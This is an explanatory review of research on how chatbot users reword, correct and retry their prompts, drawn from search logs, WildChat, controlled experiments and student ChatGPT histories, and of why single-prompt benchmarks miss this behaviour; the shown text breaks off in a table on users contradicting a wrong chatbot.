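# How chatbot users revise their prompts, and what single-prompt evaluations miss

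## Prompt revision and single-prompt evaluation

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text. The message a user types to it in ordinary language is called a prompt. Often the first answer is not what the user wanted. The user then rewords the request, adds a detail, points out a mistake, starts a new conversation or gives up. Researchers call the rewording and correcting prompt revision, or reformulation.

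Most tests of language models leave out prompt revision. Researchers send each model one finished prompt per task and grade its one answer. The score measures a model's first try at a carefully prepared request. It is a weaker guide to how well people do when they can try again, and the difference depends on how often they try again and whether it helps.

### Revision, extension and starting over

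A revision is a message that changes or repeats an earlier request because the answer was not what the user wanted. That reason distinguishes a revision from an extension, which is a follow-up that builds on an earlier answer without asking the chatbot to redo it.

An invented case shows the difference. A man types "Write a speech for my sister's wedding", and the chatbot returns four paragraphs of warm, general praise. He could do any of these things next:

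| His next step | What it counts as |
|---|---|
| He types "She hates sentimental speeches. Make it funny, and under a minute." | A revision. He wants the same speech, with two requirements that he left out before. |
| He types "Lovely. Now give me a one-line toast to end on." | An extension. He keeps the speech and adds to it. |
| He types "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?" | A new request. |
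| He presses "regenerate". | A second answer to an unchanged prompt. He has sent no new message, so it is not a revision, though his motive may be the same. |
| He opens a new chat and types "Write a funny one-minute wedding speech from the bride's brother." | A restart. He is revising, but the chatbot no longer has the first speech in view, and a log that stores the two chats separately shows only a first request. |

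Real messages are harder to classify. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset that pairs conversations with users' private notes on them, sorts every user message after the first into four kinds: extensions, revisions, completely new requests and "new variations", which approach a related task from another angle. A language model applied the labels by comparing each user message with the previous one, without the chatbot's answer in between. This is enough to catch the tablecloth, but it is less reliable for "make it shorter", which the brother might type because the speech disappointed him or because he had always meant to trim a full draft. Users often leave such reasons out of their messages, so any count of revisions from text alone involves some guesswork.

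### What a single-prompt test holds fixed

A single-prompt benchmark, or one-shot evaluation, is a fixed list of tasks with a way of marking them. (One-shot prompting is different and means putting one worked example into the prompt.) Two well-known benchmarks are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such benchmarks typically call for a short, specific answer that a program can check. A script sends each question in a new conversation and compares the reply with an answer key. The score is the share of correct replies. Where no key can exist, as with an essay, a second language model, called a model judge, often grades the answer in place of a person.

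This procedure fixes several things that vary when a person uses a chatbot. The prompt's wording does not depend on the model's earlier answers, and nobody decides whether a poor answer is worth another attempt. The request is also complete from the start, because the question's author included everything the grader will look for. Users' own prompts are often underspecified, meaning that they leave out a requirement the answer must meet, such as the brother's one-minute limit.

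There are good reasons to test every model on the same fixed prompts. No model can score higher because it had a more patient user, and anyone can rerun the test on next year's models and compare the results.

A benchmark can include several prompts per conversation and still leave out how users react to the model's answers. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, was among the first benchmarks for following instructions over several turns. A turn is one message in a conversation, though some studies, including this one, count only the user's messages. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and mathematics. They fixed the second message in advance, so it did not depend on the model's first answer.

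In one mathematics item, the model must first find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and then find x such that f(x) = 0. The correct answer to the first part is 0, so x = 2 solves the second. A model that gets the first part wrong still receives the same second part, whereas a student might have told it to check its arithmetic. One of the writing items looks more like a revision. After writing a travel post about Hawaii, the model must rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. But the instruction is the same however good or bad the post is.

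Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) call this kind of test static in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on longer conversations. In their formal description, an interactive test draws the next user message from a probability distribution P(· | h, r), where h is the conversation up to and including the user's latest message and r is the model's response to it. A different response can therefore lead to a different follow-up. In a static test, the follow-up is fixed in advance, so r has no effect on it. Li and colleagues classify the MT-Bench family as largely static. Newer designs relax some of these limits by giving the model one task in pieces, or by having a language model play the user.

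### How one retry can reverse a ranking

Suppose that users may try once more after a failure. Let s be the probability that the first answer succeeds, p the probability that a user whose first answer failed tries again, and r, from here on, the probability that the retry works. The probability of success in the end is

s + (1 − s) × p × r

The second term is the share of tasks that failed at first but succeeded when users retried them. The figures for the two models below are invented.

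| | s | p | r | Success after at most one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.835 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.847 |

A single-prompt benchmark puts model A ten points ahead of model B. If users can retry once, model B leads by a little over one point, because it recovers well when a user corrects it and model A mostly does not.

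The reversal happens only under fairly particular conditions. If the two models shared the same p and the same r, model A would still have the higher total, because the total rises with s whenever p × r is below 1. With the values of r in the table, model B has the higher total only when p is above 0.625. If half of the disappointed users gave up, model A's total would be 0.825 and model B's 0.805. Model B also requires more effort from its users, since 21 in every 100 write a second message, compared with 14 for model A.

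The formula assumes that users never replace a correct answer with a wrong one by asking again. It also combines noticing a failure and acting on it into one number, p, which can differ between models because some mistakes are easier to spot. A benchmark that sends one prompt measures only s. Estimating p requires observing users, and r depends on what they write in their second prompt.

### Retrying in web search and with scripted chatbots

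People were rewording failed requests long before language models, and search engines logged the changes. *Analyzing and Evaluating Query Reformulation Strategies in Web Search Logs* (Huang and Efthimiadis, 2009) defines a reformulation as "a modification to a search query that addresses the same information need". For example, someone who searches for "pizza Seattle" and dislikes the results might try "sausage pizza Seattle". The researchers sorted reformulations in AOL search logs into 13 types and used clicks as a sign of whether each type helped. Adding words, removing words, substituting a related word and correcting the spelling were among the changes more likely to lead to a click. Users who only reordered the words often clicked the same result as before or none.

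Estimates of how common reformulation was depended on what was counted. Huang and Efthimiadis cite earlier estimates that 28% of all queries were reformulations, or 37% excluding exact repeats, and that 52% of users reformulated their queries. These estimates can all be correct, since most users may reformulate even if most queries are not reformulations.

The rule for recognising a reformulation also mattered. Jansen, Booth and Spink (2009), in *Patterns of Query Reformulation During Web Searching*, analysed 1,523,072 queries from 964,780 sessions, or about 1.6 queries per session, all from one day in May 2005 on the search engine Dogpile. Their program assumed a new topic, and so a new session, whenever a query had no word in common with the user's previous one. Huang and Efthimiadis describe a searcher who went from "how to calculate nutritional values" to "weight watchers calculator",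 a reformulation that this rule would miss and their own classifier did miss.

A search query mostly has to stand alone, but a chatbot can interpret a follow-up in light of earlier messages, so users can send follow-ups that aren't repairs. In a small student project, *A Qualitative Analysis on Query Reformulation Types in Conversational Search Scenarios*, Walboomers and Hauff asked 47 people to question a search bot about NASA missions. Of the queries after the first, 29% rephrased an earlier question, 1% repeated one almost exactly, 57% asked something new on the same topic, and 13% changed the topic. Walboomers and Hauff call all of these "reformulating queries", but at most the 30% that rephrased or repeated a question could be revisions in the sense used here. The percentages are no guide to present-day chatbots, because the bot was weak and participants had a guideline of about 15 messages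 each.

*Collaborating with a Text-Based Chatbot* (Rapp, Boldi and colleagues, 2023), presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is a naturalistic study, meaning that the people in it had their own problems to solve rather than tasks set by researchers. The team read 1,060 conversations (12,477 exchanges) between customers of the Italian telecoms company TIM and its customer-service bot, all from one day in September 2019. The bot matched each message to one of a set of known intentions and then led the customer through a flowchart, rather than using a language model as ChatGPT does. When the match failed, it apologised and asked, "Can you repeat it in a simpler way?"

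Customers simplified their messages but also revised them in several other ways. One who had typed only "New iban" expanded it into a full sentence about changing the direct debit account, which the researchers call complexification. Another replaced an abbreviation for "bank account" that the bot had not recognised. Others cut a long story down to its main complaint, corrected typing errors or put the important words in capitals. A minority repeated the same sentence word for word, which mostly failed. In more than two-thirds of the conversations, customers kept cooperating after misunderstandings and used more than one strategy.

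That persistence probably does not carry over directly to other chatbots. This bot reported its failures and asked customers to reword, while a language model will usually produce a fluent answer even if it has misinterpreted the request. Many of the customers also had poor alternatives and pressing problems, such as a dead internet connection or an unwanted charge. Rapp and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of a banking chatbot, whose users abandoned the conversation more often than they reworded, perhaps because they could turn to a website or customer support. The researchers had also removed 1,052 records in which the customer only said hello or typed nothing.

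### Two public chat logs

Much of what researchers know about how people revise their prompts comes from chat logs, which are records of conversations between users and a chatbot. Companies seldom release their logs, so much of the research relies on two public collections.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. GPT-3.5 answered 76% of them and GPT-4 the rest. The service required no account and was hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Zhao and colleagues expect that most users had some connection to IT. The largest groups of users were in the United States, Russia and China, and a little over half of the turns were in English.

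The other, older log, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors could try 25 models, singly or side by side. Nearly half of the conversations are with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model, and fewer than 1% are with GPT-4. According to the team, most visitors were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a later analysis of hostile messages in this log, treats the conversations as evaluation sessions rather than everyday use.

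Both collections therefore record people talking to models that are now years out of date. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but its later months contain huge spikes in daily traffic, much of which does not look like conversation. For that reason, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how users' habits change over time, uses only the data from before September 2024.

Jin and colleagues found that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M consist of one prompt and one answer. (They count messages on both sides, so they call this "2 turns"; Zhao and colleagues call it one turn and put WildChat's share at about 59%.) This is a fair point in favour of single-prompt tests, because most of these conversations had no second prompt for a benchmark to leave out.

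WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, so the single-exchange ones hold only about 23% of all the answers, and roughly six answers in ten came after at least one earlier exchange. Many of those later prompts were probably extensions or changes of subject rather than revisions. Users who stopped after one answer may have been satisfied, left in annoyance, or opened a new chat. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some groups of near-identical prompts look to Zheng and colleagues like the output of scripts, so some conversations may have had no human user.

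Zhao and colleagues also read samples of the prompts and judged that many were too vague for a single exchange to meet the user's need. One user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". A prompt like that has little chance of reaching a benchmark, even one that draws on real logs. Zheng and colleagues built a test called Arena-Hard-200 from their visitors' prompts by having language models score each prompt for its value as a test question, then keeping 200 of the highest-scoring prompts. They report that this scoring effectively filters out trivial or ambiguous prompts.

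## An experiment on unmet expectations

Chat logs rarely show which answers disappointed the user. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) had 450 people work through a decision with ChatGPT and rate each answer against their expectations before they could send another prompt. After an answer that fell short, the next prompt tended to be longer and to contain more distinct words, though it took no longer to write. Liu and colleagues suggest that disappointed users add detail to their requests and seldom change their approach. Their data give some support for the added detail but provide very little evidence about changes of approach.

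### Four prompts, each answer rated

Liu and colleagues recruited 540 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They kept 450 after removing those who rushed the opening questionnaire or failed an attention check. All were adults and native English speakers, and the researchers particularly encouraged people with no chatbot experience to take part.

Each participant had one of six tasks, with 75 people per task. Three tasks required a reasoned judgement on whether employers should use AI in hiring, whether cities should use surveillance cameras, or whether everyone could adopt a carbon-neutral lifestyle. The other three required a ranking of three diets, three home insulation materials, or the best apps for managing asthma. The researchers had adjusted the tasks in pilot tests so that people would need several prompts to complete them.

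Before the chat, participants reported how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa. They also rated how fully they expected ChatGPT to manage each of 18 tasks, such as explaining something or summarising online information.

Participants then had up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT and had to send at least four prompts. After every answer, the interface required them to state whether it exceeded, met or did not meet their expectations before they could send another prompt. Researchers call this judgement expectation confirmation. It depends on what the user expected rather than on whether the answer is true, so users can rate a false answer as exceeding their expectations or a good one as not meeting them.

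### Habits from older tools

The study's main hypothesis draws on functional fixedness, a term from psychology for the tendency to use a thing only in familiar ways. In Karl Duncker's classic demonstration, people who had to mount a candle on a door often failed to see that they could empty a box of tacks and use it as a shelf. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to software. Someone used to a search engine might send ChatGPT a series of separate queries, and someone used to Alexa might give it commands. Neither would find out what a longer conversation could do.

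The researchers infer fixedness from the link between participants' past use of these tools and what they expected or typed in the experiment. They did not test whether any participant was actually stuck, for example by suggesting another approach and seeing who adopted it. People who use search engines every day may also differ from those who rarely do in age, occupation or patience, any of which could affect how they write.

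The correlations with expectations were weak. Frequent users of search engines expected slightly less of ChatGPT as a summariser, and frequent ChatGPT users expected slightly more of it on social and ethical questions. All the statistically significant correlations were between 0.09 and 0.13 in size, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 1% to 2%.

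The frequent searchers' typical prompt was about 60 characters long, compared with 23 for people who seldom searched. Liu and colleagues describe the frequent searchers' style as structured and keyword-driven, but on length alone, the occasional searchers' prompts looked more like search queries. Some people do switch styles between search engines and chatbots. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a small study of people using both web search and a chatbot, two participants said they typed keywords into the search engine and full questions into the chatbot, and seven others did the same without mentioning it.

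### What changed after a disappointing answer

To find out how people reacted to a poor answer, Liu and colleagues sorted prompts into three groups by the rating of the answer just before them. They compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the observations and checks whether some groups tend to rank higher than others. The test produces a number, H, and with three groups, an H above about 6 is significant at the usual 5% level.

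| What they measured | H | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the next prompt | 10.15 | Longer after a missed expectation than after a met or exceeded one |
| Distinct words in the next prompt | 13.25 | More after a missed expectation than after a met or exceeded one |
| Time taken to write it | 0.12 | No detectable difference |
| Time spent reading the answer | 5.29 | No significant difference |

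The two significant results are nearly the same, since longer prompts usually contain more distinct words. Liu and colleagues do not report typical lengths for the three groups, so readers cannot tell whether disappointed users added two words or twenty. Dividing H by the number of observations minus one gives a rough effect size. Each participant sent at least three prompts after the first, or at least 1,350 in all. If each of these counted as one observation, the rating of the previous answer accounts for less than 1% of the variation in rank for both length and number of distinct words.

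"Longer" here also means longer than the prompts that followed better answers, not longer than the same person's previous prompt. Suppose one participant always writes 80 characters and is usually disappointed, while another always writes 30 and is usually pleased. Their pooled prompts would be longer on average after disappointing answers, even though neither person changed how much they wrote.

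In the experiment, people who had never or only occasionally used ChatGPT rated its answers lower than frequent users did, and they also wrote longer prompts (a median of 59 characters, compared with 45). That difference between people could produce at least part of the main result. Comparing each participant's prompts after good and bad answers would separate the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

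They interpret the lack of any difference in writing time as a sign that people adjusted their requests quickly, without hesitating. Another possible explanation is that participants copied from the task description, which stayed on screen throughout the chat. Less experienced users' prompts often resembled it closely, and pasting in another sentence from it would lengthen a prompt in very little time.

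The evidence suggesting that people seldom changed their approach is weaker, because length and vocabulary cannot distinguish a new approach from more of the old one. Telling ChatGPT to answer as a doctor would, or to ask questions before ranking the diets, would also make a prompt longer. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the prompts into types, such as requests for more specific information and feedback on the previous answer. But they report the types by users' experience and position in the conversation, not by whether the previous answer had disappointed the user.

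Some prompts that followed a low rating may not have been revisions, because participants who still had to write two more prompts could ignore a poor answer and ask about something else. The analysis also doesn't check whether the answer to the next prompt was any better, so it gives no estimate of how often a retry works (r in the formula for success after one retry).

Studies of image generators do support the idea that people revise by adding detail. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) analysed prompts sent to Midjourney and found that they became longer and grammatically more complex as users kept trying. One explanation it offers is that seeing the picture makes people realise what they forgot to describe. *ArtWhisperer* (2023) asked people to reproduce a target image and found that they stayed close to their earlier prompts even when these scored poorly. On average, 48.6% of their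 changes still improved the score.

### Similarity between one prompt and the next

Liu and colleagues also measured how far people moved from one prompt to the next. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program calculates from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine similarity is

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when the texts have little in common. The table gives the median for each group. "Rare" covers people who had never used the tool or used it less than once a week, "regular" means at least weekly, and "frequent" means daily or almost daily.

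| Prompts compared | ChatGPT: rare | ChatGPT: regular | ChatGPT: frequent | Search engines: rare | Search engines: regular | Search engines: frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd with 1st | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 3rd with 2nd | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 4th with 3rd | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5th with 4th | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

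People who were new to ChatGPT or rarely used it stayed closer to their previous prompt at every step, and all four comparisons were significant. But revision did not increase steadily with experience, since regular users changed their prompts at least as much as frequent users. Individuals also varied widely. For the second prompt, the middle half of rare users' scores spanned 0.56, more than four times the gap between their median and that of frequent users.

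Search engine use showed the opposite pattern, with the most frequent searchers changing their prompts least. This result is less certain, because the differences were significant only for the fourth and fifth prompts, and the average similarity that Liu and colleagues calculated for each whole session did not differ significantly between the search groups. The median of these averages was in fact slightly higher for rare searchers (0.145) than for frequent ones (0.126).

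They interpret high similarity as rigidity and low similarity as flexible exploration. But a prompt that corrects an earlier one has to resemble it. If someone asks for a ranking of insulation materials and then asks again with "for a cold climate" added, the two prompts will be very similar, but the revision is sensible. One participant's entire prompt was "What about foam?", which shares little with a long opening question but is probably an extension. People who rarely used ChatGPT were also less pleased with the answers, so they may have stayed close to their earlier prompts because they had more to fix.

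Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) give a further reason for doubt in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to an older or a newer version of the image generator DALL-E and gave them at least ten attempts to copy a picture. People with the newer version got closer to the target, and their successive prompts were more alike. They may have kept the same approach because it was working. Each prompt started afresh, so participants had to retype most of the description to make a small change, whereas a ChatGPT user can write "make it shorter" and keep the rest.

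A single similarity score also mixes changes of wording with changes of meaning. Swapping "cheapest" for "most durable" changes few characters but asks for something different, while rephrasing a whole question may not change what it asks for. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of people who repeatedly edited their instructions to a model that labels data, measured changes of wording and meaning separately. One score counted the edits needed to turn one version into the next, and the other compared embeddings, as Liu and colleagues did.

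Another problem with all the comparisons by experience is that the paper gives two conflicting accounts of how much its participants had used these tools.

| | In the table of prior use | In the description of the final sample |
|---|---|---|
| Never or only occasionally used ChatGPT | 58% | 37% |
| Used ChatGPT regularly | 22% | 33% |
| Used ChatGPT daily or almost daily | 20% | 30% |
| Used search engines at least weekly | 58% | 85% |

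The two figures for rare users, 58% and 37%, equal about 262 and 167 of the 450 people. Screening cannot explain the gap. If 58% described all 540 recruits, about 314 of them would have been rare users, and screening would have had to remove 147 to leave 167. Liu and colleagues removed only 90 people. If 37% described all the recruits instead, there would have been about 200 rare users before screening, too few to leave 262 afterward. The table fits better with the researchers' remark that most participants were not very familiar with ChatGPT. The uncertainty affects the comparisons between rare and frequent users, but not the finding about longer prompts, which depends only on the ratings.

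### Satisfaction and the number of prompts

After the chat, participants rated their satisfaction with the whole session. Satisfaction rose with the share of answers that had exceeded their expectations (a correlation of 0.17) and fell with the share that had missed them (−0.14). It also correlated with the ratings of the first answer (0.16) and the last (0.15). The strongest correlation, 0.19, was with the average time people spent writing a prompt, but even that explains less than 4% of the variation in satisfaction. Liu and colleagues suggest that careful writers felt more in control. Another possibility is that conscientious people both write slowly and give kinder ratings.

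Participants also judged how well they had done the task. This judgement was again related to the share of answers that exceeded expectations (0.15), but not significantly related to the share that missed them.

The number of prompts was not correlated with satisfaction (0.002) or self-rated success (−0.001). Extra prompts may still make a difference to users, because a correlation is unlikely to appear when one of the two measures barely varies. In most of the groups that Liu and colleagues compared, the median was four prompts, the required minimum, so at least half of the people in those groups stopped as soon as they could.

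Many participants might have stopped sooner if the rules had let them. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who used a chatbot to learn about debated topics sent 3.11 prompts on average, and about six in ten WildChat conversations ended after one prompt. The experiment also cannot show how often disappointed users try again, because participants could not give up after a single bad answer, as real users often do.

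Rating the answers may have changed what participants did next. Someone who has just clicked "does not meet my expectation" and must write another prompt is encouraged to fix the problem, but might not have stopped to judge the answer outside an experiment. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group that chatted without rating, so the size of any such effect is unknown. *ThoughtTrace* avoids assigned topics by collecting private notes from people doing their own tasks, though writing a note can also make someone stop and reflect. Long-term logs can show whether the same users change their prompting habits as they gain experience, which a single 20-minute session cannot.

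### When researchers set the expectations

Liu and colleagues do not appear to have repeated the experiment. Liu's 2025 CV lists the paper among manuscripts under review or posted online. It also lists a $20,000 award from Microsoft for work on functional fixedness. The *Publications* list kept by Liu's research group, the HCIR Lab, includes works as recent as 2026 but not the paper or a follow-up to it.

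In the closest later test, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, a different team, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), controlled what people expected instead of only asking about it. Each of the 162 participants read a page introducing a chatbot and then used one. A third read an accurate description, a third read about a stronger model than the one they got, such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5, and the rest read about a weaker one. Everyone then recreated an image, wrote a message to a recruiter, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. After each task they gave the same kind of three-way rating that Liu and colleagues had used.

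Participants also gave their opinion of the model, including how useful and how intelligent it was, before and after the session. Expectation ratings one standard deviation higher predicted a change in opinion about half a standard deviation more favourable. The quality of participants' work did not significantly predict any change in opinion, perhaps partly because quality was hard to measure. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters agreed with one another. Even so, the results suggest that an answer can miss a user's expectations without being bad, so a benchmark could give full marks to an answer that the user found disappointing.

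The prompts changed in the opposite direction from the one Liu and colleagues found. In the task with the initials, people whose model had been oversold sent more and shorter messages than the others, with less time between them. Morabito and colleagues think they were repeatedly asking for something the model was failing to deliver. People whose model had been undersold wrote fewer, longer messages. The difference was smaller for the recruiter message and inconsistent for the image.

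The two experiments measure slightly different things. Liu and colleagues looked at the prompt right after a disappointing answer, while Morabito and colleagues averaged over a whole task. By design, participants whose model had been oversold also had a weaker model on average, so they may have sent short, rapid messages as much because of poor answers as because of inflated expectations. The type of task probably matters too. Someone who dislikes a joke can type "another one", but someone who gets a vague comparison of insulation materials has to explain what is missing.

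## How people word a second try in real chat logs

When users try again, they often write something short that makes sense only in light of the earlier messages, such as "no i mean without using boolean". Estimates of how common such messages are range from under 1% of messages to about 30%, mostly because researchers classify similar messages differently.

### Re-attempts in WildChat

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model on users' reactions to its answers, so in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* they first measured how often users react. They had GPT-4o sort the follow-up messages in WildChat into four classes. The third column of the table shows their figures recalculated without the first message of each conversation.

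| Class | Share of user messages | Share of follow-ups | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.07% | | |
| New request | 40.40% | 55.4% | "teach me speak english", after a question about talking to a girl |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% | 36.3% | "i said 2000 + word" |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% | 6.5% | The same request with "Best" added |
| Positive feedback | 1.25% | 1.7% | "Thank you" |

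The two kinds of re-attempt make up 31% of user messages and 43% of follow-ups. These figures seem to leave out most single-prompt conversations. If first requests are 27.07% of the messages, the average conversation had about 3.7 user messages, compared with 2.54 across WildChat. If follow-ups throughout WildChat had the same mix, re-attempts would be about 26% of all user messages.

Re-attempts without feedback give the chatbot little information about what to change. One user typed "give me some promt for ask Ai to design to me wallpeper phone" and then sent the same sentence with "Best" before "promt". ChatGPT could infer that the first list fell short, but not what a better one would contain. Another user asked for 20 summer-camp themes, then for 20 more "creative" ones, and then typed "give me 20 more". Jin and colleagues also classed that last message as a re-attempt without feedback,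 though the user may have liked the creative themes and wanted a longer list.

Some re-attempts with feedback are obvious. One user asked for a 2,000-word essay on political ideologies, then replied "i said 2000 + word". The complaint was probably fair, since the essay ran to roughly 9,500 characters, or about 1,600 words at six characters per word. But the user also changed the requirement slightly while claiming to repeat it, because the original request had no plus sign.

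Other prompts labelled re-attempts may not be revisions. One user asked what wearing a hood signified in a particular world, apparently a fictional one, and then how its different social classes saw the practice. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a re-attempt because it reveals which angle the user cared about. It could equally be an extension, which *ThoughtTrace* classes separately. The re-attempt count also misses some revisions, because the "new request" class includes prompts that substantially reformulate the original. Jin and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4o's labels against human judgement, so 43% is a loose estimate of how many follow-ups are revisions.

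GPT-4o classified 83% of user messages after the fifth turn as re-attempts with feedback. This may mean that long conversations consist mostly of people struggling to get one thing right, but GPT-4o was given only an "initial request" and a "current request", without the chatbot's answers. If "initial" means the message that opened the conversation, the eighth message in a chat about one short story could count as a re-attempt at the first, even if the user had liked every scene so far.

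Re-attempts with feedback averaged 272 characters, while first requests averaged 725. A first request often has to supply background or pasted text that a correction doesn't need to repeat. Liu, Karimnazarov and White found that prompts got longer after disappointing answers, but this doesn't conflict with these averages because their experiment compared follow-ups only with other follow-ups.

### What students typed after a bad answer

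In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the complete chat histories of 36 undergraduates at one American university. The 10,536 messages date from December 2022 to January 2024. The researchers read 1,882 of them to develop a set of categories, and GPT-4o then gave every message a single label. In a check of 100 messages from each of the five main categories, GPT-4o agreed well with a human coder, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.75 to 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The check did not cover subcategories such as "interaction repair or prompt revision".

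Roughly 63 messages fell into that subcategory, about 6% of the 1,057 in which students reacted to ChatGPT or to the conversation itself. They made up 0.6% of the log, about a fiftieth of the share that Jin and colleagues found in WildChat.

Much of the gap probably comes from the rule of one label per message, which applied even when a message both corrected an answer and asked for more work. The codebook lists "make it shorter and more concise" under editing and "no i need just summary key points like 4 or 5 bullet points!" under summarising, despite the opening "no". "Thats still wrong" counts as frustration, and a request for a simpler explanation counts as clarification. Counting all the frustration and clarification messages as repairs raises the share to about 3%.

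The denominator also includes labels that describe ChatGPT's replies, which make up 22% of the total. The students' tasks may also have given them less reason to revise. The phrase "Group of answer choices", which comes from pasted quiz questions, appears 1,391 times, and a student who gets an answer to one quiz question would naturally send the next question.

The messages that did get the repair label typically begin with "i mean", "no i meant" or another way of saying no. One student wrote "no i mean about me" and then explained that they were studying computer science and needed a sample script. Another wrote "i meant Hammett: 'Crooked Souls'" to name the story they had in mind. A third told ChatGPT to keep the whole essay and cut around 300 words from it.

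All three students present the new message as an explanation of the old one. A reader can't tell from the opening words whether ChatGPT misread a clear request or the student left something out and noticed only on seeing the answer.

### Correcting, rejecting and insisting

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) returned to the same logs in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*. They use "repair literacy" for the skill of working out why an AI system has failed and recovering from it, which they think students develop through use rather than teaching. They describe three recurring ways of responding to a bad answer:

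- Some students corrected the output as if they were fixing code, as in "no, I don't want to ever use ifelse function in my code".
- Others rejected the answer ("that's wrong tho") and then restated what they wanted.
- A few insisted on a particular answer, as in "i said its A, so say that".

The researchers think the insistent students believed ChatGPT was holding back the right answer and would give it if they kept pushing. A student who already knew the answer was A might instead have just wanted an explanation that led to A.

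The team searched the logs for typical phrases, allowing for spelling mistakes. "Wrong" appeared 80 times, "rewrite" 56 times, "fix it" and similar phrases 40 times, "doesn't work" 34 times and "try again" 6 times. ChatGPT wrote "I apologize" 415 times. None of these counts measures failures exactly, because "rewrite" may be an ordinary request to edit a paragraph, and ChatGPT also apologised when it declined to do something.

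The best-informed corrections did part of ChatGPT's work. A chemical engineering student was using it to derive an equation for the level of liquid in a tank with two inflows. The student objected, "you forgot to include the density", and proposed

ρA(dh/dt) = w₁ + w₂ − w

ρ is the liquid's density, A is the tank's cross-sectional area, and h is the height of the liquid. The left side is the rate at which mass builds up in the tank, and the right side is the rate at which mass flows in minus the rate at which it flows out. Someone who did not understand mass balances probably could not have written the second prompt, so the chance that a retry works depends on the user's knowledge as well as the model.

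Not every student became blunter after a mistake. When ChatGPT had repeatedly got a logic question wrong, one student patiently presented it again and added, "there is no issue tho". Others said nothing and moved on, so even a perfect count of repair messages would miss some failures that students noticed.

According to Ammari and colleagues, students learned with experience that adding constraints to a prompt helped. In the logs, one student appended "if it helps v(0) = 0" to a problem. When a broad request failed, others pasted in a specific error message or asked about a single variable. Students rarely made a request broader. The researchers give examples but do not compare each student's early prompts with later ones, so some students may have already had this habit from using search engines or asking teachers for help.

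### Do students who revise more use ChatGPT less?

The 2025 paper also tested whether students' behaviour in one week predicted how much they used ChatGPT in the next. The researchers entered each student's weekly count of each message type into a linear regression. When a student's count of prompt revisions was one standard deviation higher, the model predicted about 12.6 fewer interactions the following week, with the other counts held constant. When the count of apologies from ChatGPT was one standard deviation higher, it predicted about 30.8 more.

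Ammari and colleagues conclude that students tire of having to manage the chatbot but are more willing to return when it admits a mistake, a reward they call "repair gratification". The data are too thin to establish this. ChatGPT often apologises because a student has just objected, so apologies and corrections tend to rise together. When two predictors are closely linked, a regression can assign them large effects with opposite signs even if neither has much effect. This is a serious risk with about 40 types of message and only 36 students.

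The academic calendar is another possible explanation. Use surged around midterms and finals and fell during breaks. A student might revise many prompts in the last week of exams and then stop using ChatGPT because the term was over.

The researchers' second model, which estimates how long students kept using ChatGPT, has similar problems. It uses 23 predictors for 34 students. Inconsistent answers are associated with longer use in this model, but with less use the following week in the weekly regression. Both could be true over different periods, but neither estimate is precise enough to show this.

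The apology count also combines very different experiences. In one debugging conversation of 91 turns, ChatGPT apologised in 15 of them without producing a working fix, and the student gave up. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge that their regression counts those apologies the same as an apology followed by a correct answer.

### Arguing with a chatbot that is plainly wrong

Counts show little about how one correction leads to the next. In a linguistics master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) studied 24 WildChat conversations in which users kept objecting to factual errors. Erdal used conversation analysis, which examines how each message responds to the one before it, analysed excerpts from six of the conversations in detail, and identified four things users did.

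| What the user does | Erdal's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the answer | Counterinforming | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" |
| Asks for something they already know | Known answer request | "give me the lyrics", from someone who had quoted part of the hymn |
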